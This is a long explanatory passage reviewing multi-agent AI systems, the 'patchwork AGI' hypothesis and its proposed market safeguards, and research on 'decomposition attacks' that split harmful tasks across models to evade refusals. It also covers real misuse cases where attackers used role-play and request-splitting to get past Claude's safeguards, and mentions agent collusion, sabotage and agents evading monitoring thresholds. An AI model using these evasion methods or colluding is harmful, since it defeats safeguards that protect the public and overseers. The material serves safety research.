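Semgrep did not test the very small models that made AISLE's result striking. In both of Semgrep's conditions, a person had already chosen the right file out of a whole operating system.

A scaffold could show a cheap model every function in turn instead of choosing among them. Fort recommends this, arguing that broad coverage can make up for lower intelligence, but it risks false alarms. After a reader noted that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD function, AISLE ran six models on the corrected code three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the models reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both the flawed and corrected versions.

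At that rate, scanning 10,000 functions of which ten are flawed would produce ten true reports and about 6,660 false ones. The rate may well be lower on ordinary code, since a corrected function still looks much like a flawed one. But even at a tenth of that rate, false reports would outnumber true ones by more than 60 to one, so the system's usefulness depends on how well its reports are checked. According to Fort, Anthropic's own scaffold ranks files by how exposed they are to attack, lets the model test its ideas, and uses a program that detects memory errors to confirm that a suspected flaw causes a crash. With a check of that kind, a small model could be useful despite many false alarms, but someone still has to read the reports of flaws that don't cause a crash.

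AISLE's complete system has a strong public record. Fort counts more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, and AISLE says that it and Anthropic each received credit for three FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle. This is better evidence for the value of a system than the single-call test is, because nobody told the system where to look. But it is weak evidence about small models, because AISLE uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, and the tally doesn't show what any of them would have found alone.

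### What happens when the parts are already strong?

Scaffolds can also combine copies of a leading model. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the compiler can build a working Linux kernel.

In a larger case, Anthropic set out to have AI agents write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched the scaffold to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University. Their laboratory, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's central idea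 as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

Agents could see from the tree which statements were ready to prove, so none had to remember the whole project. Prove2Me also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made checking faster, and attached a plain-language description to each statement so that agents could find and reuse earlier work. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days, with about six billion output tokens and 13 million lines of code. Human researchers occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the statement of the theorem.

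This before-and-after account suggests that the platform mattered a great deal, but it is not a controlled test. Anthropic reports no matched budget for the failed attempts, and about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from those attempts.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. Each helper had its own isolated machine with Lean, a file editor and a command line. They shared a code repository and an ordinary database, which they used to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the tokens and a seventh of the length. The team produced about two million output tokens per agent, which would cost about $80,000 in total at the price of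 $40 per million given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), before counting the text that the agents read.

The two runs don't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold, because too much else changed. The second team used a newer model and at least ten times as many agents. It also started with 47 lemmas already proved in the first run and 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. The milestones divided the proof into pieces in advance, which was part of what the Prove2Me tree had done before. The second run took less time partly because it had more agents. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours put in 28,700 agent-hours, more than the 26,400 that a hundred agents would put in over 11 days. The saving in tokens is better evidence of efficiency, but the newer model, the lemmas and the milestones could each explain some of it.

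Measuring the scaffold's contribution would require running the same model with and without the shared database, using the same starting material and token budget. Running a single agent on the same budget would show what the team added. The November run does show that a strong model with general tools and a good outline can manage without a specialised platform, though it still needed somewhere to track the work and Lean to check it.

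The team's structure probably helped too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as equals with separate goals. A lead with 999 helpers is close to the first arrangement. A team also doesn't need a single owner or a large budget. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers connected agents from three personal subscriptions through Prove2Me, and in three days the agents completed a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

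## Could many limited agents together amount to a general intelligence?

In the systems described so far, someone chose to connect the parts. Agents that belong to different companies could also come to work together without anyone planning the result. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do any task people routinely do, might arise this way. Its "patchwork AGI" would be a network of agents that can do all those tasks between them, although no single agent can. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about future networks. The possibility matters for safety because developers mostly test and align one system at a time, and nobody would be responsible for testing the network.

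### How a network could become general first

The argument starts from the uneven skills of individual models, which may solve a doctoral-level science problem and then fail at something trivial. Scaffolds widen the gaps between skills, because scaffolding code written for one kind of work can make an agent worse at others. Most jobs also don't need the best model, so businesses buy a cheaper one that is good enough, and developers supply specialised agents for each niche.

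Agents with different skills can gain by trading tasks. In the paper's example, an agent that has to produce a financial report asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them with code, then writes the summary itself. In a market, agents could buy the skills they lack without a central planner assigning the work. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, teams of agents did best on financial analysis but did worse than single agents on some other tasks.

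Trade on this scale requires cheap coordination, which shared standards help provide. The Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent carries messages between agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while deploying and connecting agents is expensive, which would delay any general ability. If those costs fall to nearly zero, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

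If the agents had enough skills between them and could coordinate easily enough, the network could do every ordinary task before any one model could. This might happen gradually, or suddenly if someone connects existing agents through a better orchestrator. It might also go unnoticed, since no individual agent would have changed. If people filled some of the gaps in the network's abilities, it would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, by the paper's definition, as long as the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs such as physical work.

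A network that includes the best available model can, with good routing, do at least what that model does, so almost by definition it becomes general no later than the model. The hypothesis that many limited agents could together amount to a general intelligence is only interesting if the network gets there well before the model and its lead comes from combining different agents.

The answer also depends on what counts as general. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) proposes that millions of narrow modules, such as one for diagnosing retinal disease and another for supply chains, would be a general intelligence, because much human expertise is narrow too. But a fixed collection has no module for a task that nobody foresaw, a problem that an older version of the idea addresses.

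### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described general intelligence as a set of services instead of a single agent. Translation, engineering design and planning would each be a service, and broad services would coordinate narrower ones. One essential service would develop new services. Drexler pictured the range of possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles covering it. The system would send each request to the nearest suitable tile. If a request fell in a gap, a slower service that uses more resources would build a new tile.

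Drexler's services grow out of ordinary research and development, with people guiding what developers build, while a patchwork AGI could emerge without anyone planning it. The two accounts also differ on whether the combined system would have goals. Drexler compares it to an economy, which tends to acquire resources and preserve itself without having a will. Tomašev and colleagues think a network could be more like a corporation, with aims distinct from those of its members.

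Much of what Drexler described has happened. Developers combine models with tools and other models, use language models to generate training data for later ones, and usually freeze a model's weights before release, which separates learning from use. Drexler's later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, cites the spread of compound systems and orchestration as fitting his framework.

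He seems to have underestimated how far a single system could generalise. He thought focused components were the best way to build broad abilities, and expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across the full range of human knowledge. Yet one language model can now translate, hold a conversation, write code and answer medical questions. Anthropic reports that in pre-release testing, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics.

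Drexler's claim that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" is harder to judge. He meant agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, and he still thought someone would probably build them unless others actively prevented it. The general-purpose agents that companies sell now mostly carry out bounded tasks with fixed weights. The full set of services, including one that can develop any other on request, does not exist yet.

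### Failures that need no attacker

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures between agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market. All three can happen without anyone deliberately misusing the agents.

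In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues showed that agents can fail to coordinate even when each behaves correctly. A vision model described road scenes to two copies of GPT-3.5, which then had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. The researchers had fine-tuned one copy on the American convention of moving to the right and the other on the Indian convention of moving to the left. The models failed in 2 of 40 simulations before fine-tuning and in 31 of 40 afterwards.

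This is awkward for the patchwork argument, because specialisation made the pair worse even though each agent had learned a sensible rule. But it is weak evidence about agents in general. The models are old, the researchers chose directly opposed conventions, and the agents had no earlier encounters to settle on a common rule. A single message might have prevented the problem.

Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because these failures come from incentives. Even if each agent serves its owner faithfully, together they can exhaust a shared resource. Agents can also collude without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. In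 August 2026, Anthropic reported coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in its own experiments with swarms of Claude agents.

Drexler argued that designers can readily prevent collusion. Collusion is harder when there are many actors, when they differ in knowledge and roles, and when a single defector can spoil the scheme. It is easier when a few actors with similar histories and objectives make repeated decisions that all of them can observe. A network mostly of copies of a few models may have many agents but little diversity. Tomašev and colleagues count copying as an advantage because copies are less likely to be misaligned with one another, but the same similarity would make collusion easier.

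### Governing the market

Tomašev and colleagues propose to keep agents in a controlled market and protect it with four layers of safeguards.

| Layer | Main measures | A difficulty they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled connections to the outside world, identities tied to legal owners, tamper-proof records, automatic halts | Every useful connection is also a possible escape route |
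| Safety of each agent | Alignment, resistance to malicious inputs, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox (isolated environment) | Strict containment may be impossible |
| Monitoring | Live risk indicators, trained human overseers, searches for tightly connected groups of agents | Agents may stay just below any threshold they know about |
| Law and regulation | Liability for groups of agents, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the enforcement system |

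Some of the measures come from finance. Before accepting a high-stakes job, an agent would place a deposit in escrow. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. A sudden rise in transactions, or one group's accumulation of computing resources, could trigger an automatic halt. The halt might start with higher fees or slower access for the busiest agents and, if necessary, extend to a pause on all non-essential activity.

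The paper also proposes charging agents for the harm they do to shared resources. For example, an agent that fills a common database with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee for each redundant entry.

Tomašev and colleagues think regulators may find it easier to observe and control exchanges between agents than reasoning inside a single AGI. But this requires someone to control the market in which the agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team, predicts that on the current course an agent economy will emerge spontaneously, with few barriers separating it from the human one. The proposed sandbox would instead be deliberately built and largely closed off, and agents outside it would not have to follow its rules. Those agents might also be cheaper,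 since safety checks take time and computation. The proposed remedy is safety certification that lets safer agents charge more, which works only if customers will pay the difference.

The four layers also need to fail independently. If each misses 10% of dangerous events, and their misses are unrelated, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if the layers share a blind spot that covers 1% of events, at least one in 100 gets through. The layers may well share blind spots if the agents, the AI overseers and the monitoring tools all run on the same few models.

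### Would a network stay ahead of the best single model?

Whether agents trade tasks depends partly on prices. Suppose a general agent can do a job for $1.00 and a specialist can do it for $0.20. Hiring the specialist saves money only if finding it, explaining the job and checking the result cost less than $0.80. If both agents' prices halve, that limit falls to $0.40. Coordination therefore has to get cheaper at least as fast as the agents do, or general agents will keep more of the work. But if the general agent can't do the job at all, it may be worth paying much more for help, so the case for a patchwork is strongest when agents need abilities they lack, rather than when they would only save money.

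Some coordination problems will remain even if every agent uses the same message format. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat with its user, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about the people they represented. An agent that hires another for a complex job has a similar problem, since it can pass on only the information it has about its user's wishes.

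Adding more agents also helps less if they share the same weaknesses. If every base model lacks a skill, more agents will not supply it. The agents will also not reliably catch one another's mistakes, since even different models share many of their errors. But agents that run on the same model can still differ in their tools, data and permissions. A hospital's agent, for example, may have access to records that even a more capable outside agent cannot see. These differences could sustain trade between agents even if one model were best at everything, though the network would then mainly add access rather than intelligence.

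*Position* (2026) argues that agent systems are a plausible path to AGI and notes that no single model leads on every benchmark. This doesn't show that AGI needs a network, since a model could be second-best at everything and still be general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the opposite order, in which individual agents become general first and then combine into a superintelligence. Recent progress makes this order more plausible than it was when Tomašev and colleagues wrote. In December 2025, they could cite most models' time horizon of under three hours on software tasks as evidence that individual agents were still limited. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

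### What would count as evidence?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. This test is a good start, but a network could pass it just by using more computation than any one member does. A fairer comparison would give the strongest single agent the network's tools, permissions and total budget. If that agent still failed at many tasks the network could do, the result would support the idea that limited agents can together amount to a general intelligence.

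A second comparison would replace every agent in a mixed network with a copy of the strongest model. If performance fell, the differences between models must have mattered. If it stayed the same or improved, the network's strength would come from one good model and the way its copies were organised. Every agent in the thousand-agent team that Martin describes ran an early version of Fable 5.2, so the team's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is evidence that many copies of one model can work together on a huge task, but not that different specialists can make up for one another's gaps.

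*Project Swap* provides a little evidence that the individual model matters. Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. But trading books doesn't require agents to combine different skills, so the experiment tests only part of the argument.

Markets where agents hire one another could provide better evidence. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes one where agents can make small automatic payments and build lasting reputations without human involvement. Its launch shows that the infrastructure exists, but transaction records would be more informative about whether agents have much reason to use it. The patchwork hypothesis would look stronger if agents in many fields regularly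 hired agents running different models to do work that their own models couldn't. If most of the work went to copies of one model, or if trade shrank each time a stronger model came out, that would suggest that the single model was overtaking the network.

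## What have experiments shown about splitting a harmful task across safe models?

Task splitting means dividing a task into subtasks, solving them separately and joining the results. It can make weak models more useful, as in the million-move puzzle, but it can also get around safety checks. A harmful task may consist of parts that look harmless, so a model that refuses the whole task may still solve every part if asked for each one separately. Papers usually call this a "decomposition attack".

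### Harmless answers that add up

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early formal version of the argument. Suppose a provider wants to block a text w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}), where each e is a piece of the text and S is the structure that joins the pieces. A filter compares each output with a set of permitted texts. If a user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, every piece may be in the permitted set even though w is not, and the filter never receives S. A more accurate filter would not help, because each of its decisions is already correct. They note that Isaac Asimov found a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics. Several robots can together poison a person if each does something that seems innocent to it.

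They acknowledge that the argument applies only if the attacker knows S and which pieces to ask for. Every text consists of letters, and any useful model is allowed to output letters, but an attacker would already need to know the whole text to put them in order. Splitting is useful only if the pieces contain something the attacker lacks and joining them is easier than doing the whole task.

A later paper, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), measures how much an attacker learns from the pieces, whether or not any single answer is forbidden. A small attacking model guesses the answer to a multiple-choice question, asks a larger model protected by safety filters up to six subquestions, and then guesses again. If the attacker gives the right answer a probability of p before and p′ afterwards, the leak is p′ log(p′/p). Multiplying by p′ keeps the leak small when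 the attacker still gives the right answer a low probability. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first is a leak of 1.98 and the second a leak of 0.02.

The experiment used 744 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters had flagged. On average, splitting leaked more information than PAIR, an automated jailbreak (an attempt to make a model break its own rules), and set off the filters less often. It failed when a subquestion left out context that the larger model needed, and when the original question asked for a single fact, which can't be split. Splitting therefore seems best suited to problems that require reasoning from several facts.

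### An attacker with several models

In these experiments, one protected model supplied all the missing knowledge. Jones and colleagues instead let the attacker choose among several models. Their threat model, a description of what an attacker wants and can do, starts with a set of models M. Each model m turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x). A test r gives r(o) = 1 if the output is the harmful result the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. At turn n, the attacker looks at the record τ of all earlier models, prompts and outputs, and picks the next prompt and model:

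a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The attacker wins if r(oₙ) = 1 and loses after N unsuccessful turns. The attacker can win without breaking any model's safeguards. If M contains only one model, or copies of one, the attack is ordinary misuse of a single model. Any advantage from a larger set must therefore come from differences between the models.

The definition also needs a limit on the attacker's own ability. Otherwise, someone who could already write the harmful output would count as misusing a model just by asking it to copy that output. Jones and colleagues consider attackers who are limited because they want to automate the work with a strategy fixed in advance, or because the task is beyond any human. The experiments mostly tested automation, so nobody stepped in to repair bad intermediate results. A skilled person using the same models might have succeeded more often, but would also have needed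 the models less.

Each experiment paired a capable frontier model that refused harmful requests with a weak model that usually complied. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The frontier model did the difficult part, and the weak model did the easy one. For some tasks, the researchers divided the work themselves. For others, the weak model proposed related harmless tasks, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as reference material.

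### Insecure code

In the main experiment, models had to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. There were 300 cases, from 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each. The frontier models were the three sizes of Claude 3, and the weak models were five open ones. GPT-4 judged whether each program both worked and contained the flaw.

Jones and colleagues compared the pairs with a single model given the whole task in one request, and with a single model that did both parts of the split task. The second baseline shows whether splitting helps without a second model. The table gives success rates for the weak models, alone and paired with Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the three frontier models.

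| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, split task | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Opus scored zero on both baselines because it refused every time. Llama 2 70B never exceeded 3.3% alone, yet together they reached 42.7%.

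The refusal rates help explain the jump. Llama 2 70B refused 46% of the whole tasks but only 3% of the split ones, yet its success rate hardly changed, so its main obstacle was a lack of ability, which Opus supplied, rather than refusal. Llama 2 13B refused 84% of the time even with a program from Opus to work from, so that pair's success rate was only 4%.

Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B were less clearly safe, since each succeeded about a quarter of the time without help. Adding Opus raised Mistral's success rate by 25 points, to the highest in the experiment, but raised Mixtral's by only six. With Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest frontier model, Mixtral did slightly worse than alone. Llama 2 70B with Opus is the clearest example of two models that pass a check separately and fail it together, but its gain of 39 points was not typical.

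Jones and colleagues also concluded that the risk grows as either model improves, but the evidence for this is mixed. Llama 2 70B reached 39.0% with Haiku, 39.3% with the mid-sized Sonnet and 42.7% with Opus, each with a margin of error of about three points. For that weak model, using Haiku, the cheapest of the three frontier models, for the harmless part worked nearly as well as using Opus.

### Scripts, images and tweets

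The other experiments gave smaller or less clear gains. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, the best pair, Mixtral with Opus, succeeded 21.5% of the time (about 28 scripts), against 10.8% (about 14) for the best single model. Mixtral did slightly worse when it solved the related tasks itself, which suggests that Opus's help mattered more than splitting the task.

For sexually explicit images, the researchers paired DALL-E 3, which refused such requests, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which accepted them but produced poor images. On three sets of 100 descriptions, the pair succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, while the best single-model results were 4%, 2% and 12%. The researchers judged these images by hand, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one. The image results are therefore useful support for the others, most of which depend on GPT-4's judgment.

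In the last experiment, the task was to write tweets that would lower a user's opinion of a politician. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time with the whole task, 68.0% when it split the task without help and 71.7% when Opus solved the harmless parts, so most of the gain came from splitting. When the same tweets had to work on two users, the rates were 17.7%, 25.3% and 33.7%, and about half the gain came from the second model. GPT-4 simulated the users, based on posts from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, so the results are weak evidence of whether the tweets would persuade real people.

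### Contributing to harm without a harmful output

In the final version of their paper, Jones and colleagues concluded that even perfectly aligned frontier models enable misuse without producing malicious outputs. In the code experiment, for example, Opus refused every openly harmful request and wrote ordinary programs in response to ordinary requests. Someone checking its outputs one at a time would have found nothing objectionable, but the programs raised Llama 2 70B's success rate by 39 points.

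A textbook or a public code library can also contribute to harm in this way. The experiments only partly measure how much the model adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere, which is what matters in practice. They compare each pair with single models, but not with a weak model that has a search engine or a program copied from a public website. For common programming tasks, a search engine or copied program might have replaced much of what Opus supplied.

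The results have other limits. Claude 3 Opus wrote the code and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 judged the results because expert review of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Random judging errors could not explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but a bias towards polished code might have raised the scores of programs that began with Opus. The 300 cases are not fully independent, since each programming task appears three times. Jones and colleagues made only weak attempts to jailbreak the frontier models, so a determined attacker might have got more from one of them alone.

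The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and later researchers questioned whether the tasks were harmful enough. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published. (This is not the Brown who led *Large Language Monkeys*.) The two findings may be compatible, because the direct requests in the original experiments stated a malicious purpose. If so, Opus's score of zero partly reflects the wording of the requests.

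### Uplift on questions that a weak model gets wrong

Brown and colleagues designed their test around uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with a strong model than without it. For a set of harmful tasks T, they define it as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model manages 30% and the pair manages 50%, the uplift is 20 points. The strong model's score when asked directly does not enter the formula.

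Measuring this requires tasks that the weak model can't do, that safe models refuse, and that a capable model could do if it were willing. Existing tests did not meet all three conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a collection about hazardous knowledge. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* used only WMDP questions that separate filters had flagged, so its results are better evidence about getting past filters than about getting past a model's refusals.

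Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, then filtered the results in three steps. They kept a question only if GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 agreed on the answer, if Claude refused it, and if weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. According to the main text, 4,042 of 4,800 candidates passed the agreement step, 1,227 passed the refusal step, and 50 biology questions remained at the end. An appendix instead describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total. By either count, about 1% or less of the candidates survived.

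The weak model's score is low partly because the researchers removed the questions it could answer. They also treated the answer that three models agreed on as correct. Different models share many of their errors, so some of these answers may be wrong.

The table shows how often attackers got the right answer from each strong model. Qwen2.5-7B was the weak model that split the questions and joined the answers. Splitting and the four jailbreaks were each limited to 12 calls to the strong model per question.

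| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Best result with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

The earlier work did not compare splitting with jailbreaks. In this comparison, splitting had by far its largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. It did about as well as the best jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and somewhat worse on the two models that answered most questions directly.

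GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift, because GPT-5 initially scored so low by refusing to answer. Guessing alone gets about 25%, since the questions have four options. The fair comparison is with an attacker who has only the weak model. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions and answered all the parts itself, it scored between 28% and 33%. With GPT-5's help, the score rose to 45.3% with the basic version of the attack, and to 50.6% when the researchers had fine-tuned the weak model on harmless examples of splitting. The uplift is therefore roughly 12 to 23 points over the weak model alone, or 20 to 26 points over chance. If the attacker guesses whenever it doesn't know, a score of 50.6% means that it knows about a third of the answers.

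These figures are also imprecise because they come from only 50 questions. The reported margins are about two points, but a different set of 50 questions could shift a score near 50% by seven points. The gain over the weak model is probably real, but the difference between the two versions of the attack may not be.

GPT-5's safeguards stopped part of the attack. It answered only 48.3% of the supposedly harmless subquestions and refused the rest. On ordinary WMDP questions, which models don't refuse, splitting lowered accuracy compared with asking directly, so the gains on refused questions are unlikely to have come simply from using more calls.

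The uplift shrinks when the attacker's own model is better. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% to 78%. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but it started at 34%, partly because it refused some questions. Since people can remove an open model's refusals with modest further training, that gain probably overstates what GPT-5 added. As open models improve, attackers will gain less from a strong model that refuses harmful requests on any fixed set of questions, so researchers will need harder questions to detect an uplift.

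On a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions, the uplift was smaller, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them. All of these scores come from multiple-choice questions, and picking the right option is much easier than carrying out a project, which may require laboratory skill, equipment and many correct decisions in a row. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as an imperfect substitute for a person without expertise.

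### Do current models show the same pattern?

Researchers repeated parts of this work in 2026 with newer models. In the broadest test, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks for agents working in a simulated office with databases, code repositories and messaging. The tasks included data theft, financial crime and tampering with records. GPT-4o divided each task into about six subtasks, which an agent then carried out one by one. The agent's conversation history was cleared between subtasks, so only its changes to the office systems remained.

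Six of the seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks, but only 6% to 17% when the tasks were split into parts. Their rate of complete success rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh agent, which used the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B, had refused only 24% of the whole tasks, and its success rate doubled from 16% to 32%. Three-quarters of the checks used fixed rules, such as looking for a particular change in a database, so these results depend less on an AI judge than those of Jones and colleagues.

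When an agent failed on a split task, it had usually made a mistake rather than refused. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 succeeded less often than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking rather than better safeguards.

As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It never refused but completed none of the tasks, which shows that they were hard. The researchers did not test the same model on the split versions, which are easier, so it is unclear how much of the agents' success required a strong model and how much came from dividing the work well.

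Sending the subtasks separately also raises the success rate. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) kept the subtasks the same and changed only how they delivered them. Across nine models and 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% with all the subtasks in one request, 26% with one subtask after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% with a new session for each. The share of failures due to refusal fell. This is good evidence that seeing the parts together helps models recognise a harmful purpose.

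The size of the rise varied widely between models, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no meaningful rise. The runs covered only two scenarios, one involving a weapon and one involving online fraud. An AI judge scored the attempts, and an attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of the required components. Isak and Dressman claim only that the method works on some models.

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), every model tested also gave more usable help with harmless-looking subtasks than with openly malicious requests. But the subtasks were worded differently too, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from splitting the task.

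These newer experiments confirm that splitting still reduces refusals, but the two agent studies used a single model, or models from one family, for all the parts, rather than pairing a capable model that refuses with a weak one that complies. The direct evidence for that combination still comes from Jones and colleagues and from Brown and colleagues, and the newest strong model they tested was GPT-5. An updated experiment would give the same tasks, whole and split, to the weak model alone, the strong model alone and the pair. It should also let the weak model use a search engine, to show how much of the strong model's help an attacker could find elsewhere.

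An attacker can also combine models in advance by fine-tuning an open model on a safeguarded model's answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) points out that the attacker then needs only the open model.

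## Have attackers split tasks this way in practice?

Attackers have split harmful work across many requests to one model, and some have used several models in the same operation. But no published case clearly matches the experiments, in which a weak model succeeded at a harmful task with help from a capable model that refuses to do it.

Accounts of AI misuse often fail to distinguish three practices, all of which can occur in a single operation. Splitting work across many requests to one model hides the work's purpose, which makes the model less likely to refuse. An attacker who uses several models can get help from one that another is unable or unwilling to give. Connecting a model to ordinary hacking tools lets it act on real computers instead of only giving advice.

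### Many requests to one model

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group's scaffold divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so each copy received only work that looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

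The group avoided refusals partly by splitting tasks and partly by telling Claude that its members worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key". An equally capable model that didn't refuse would have made both tactics unnecessary. Every copy was Claude, so dividing the work added speed but no knowledge that a single copy lacked. It also didn't prevent errors, and people had to check the results because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

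A later case gives clearer evidence that splitting weakens safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian actor who used free Claude accounts to build and test malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran, but not to run live attacks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor broke the projects into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. The laboratory studies found the same contrast, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so the size of the effect is unknown.

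In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group spread its requests over many sessions to hide their purpose, and ran several copies of Claude as programmer, researcher and reviewer to improve the results. Safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

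Some harmful projects already consist of separate tasks, so no one has to split them. An employee of a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with military uses through intermediaries in other countries. The work consisted of price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane.

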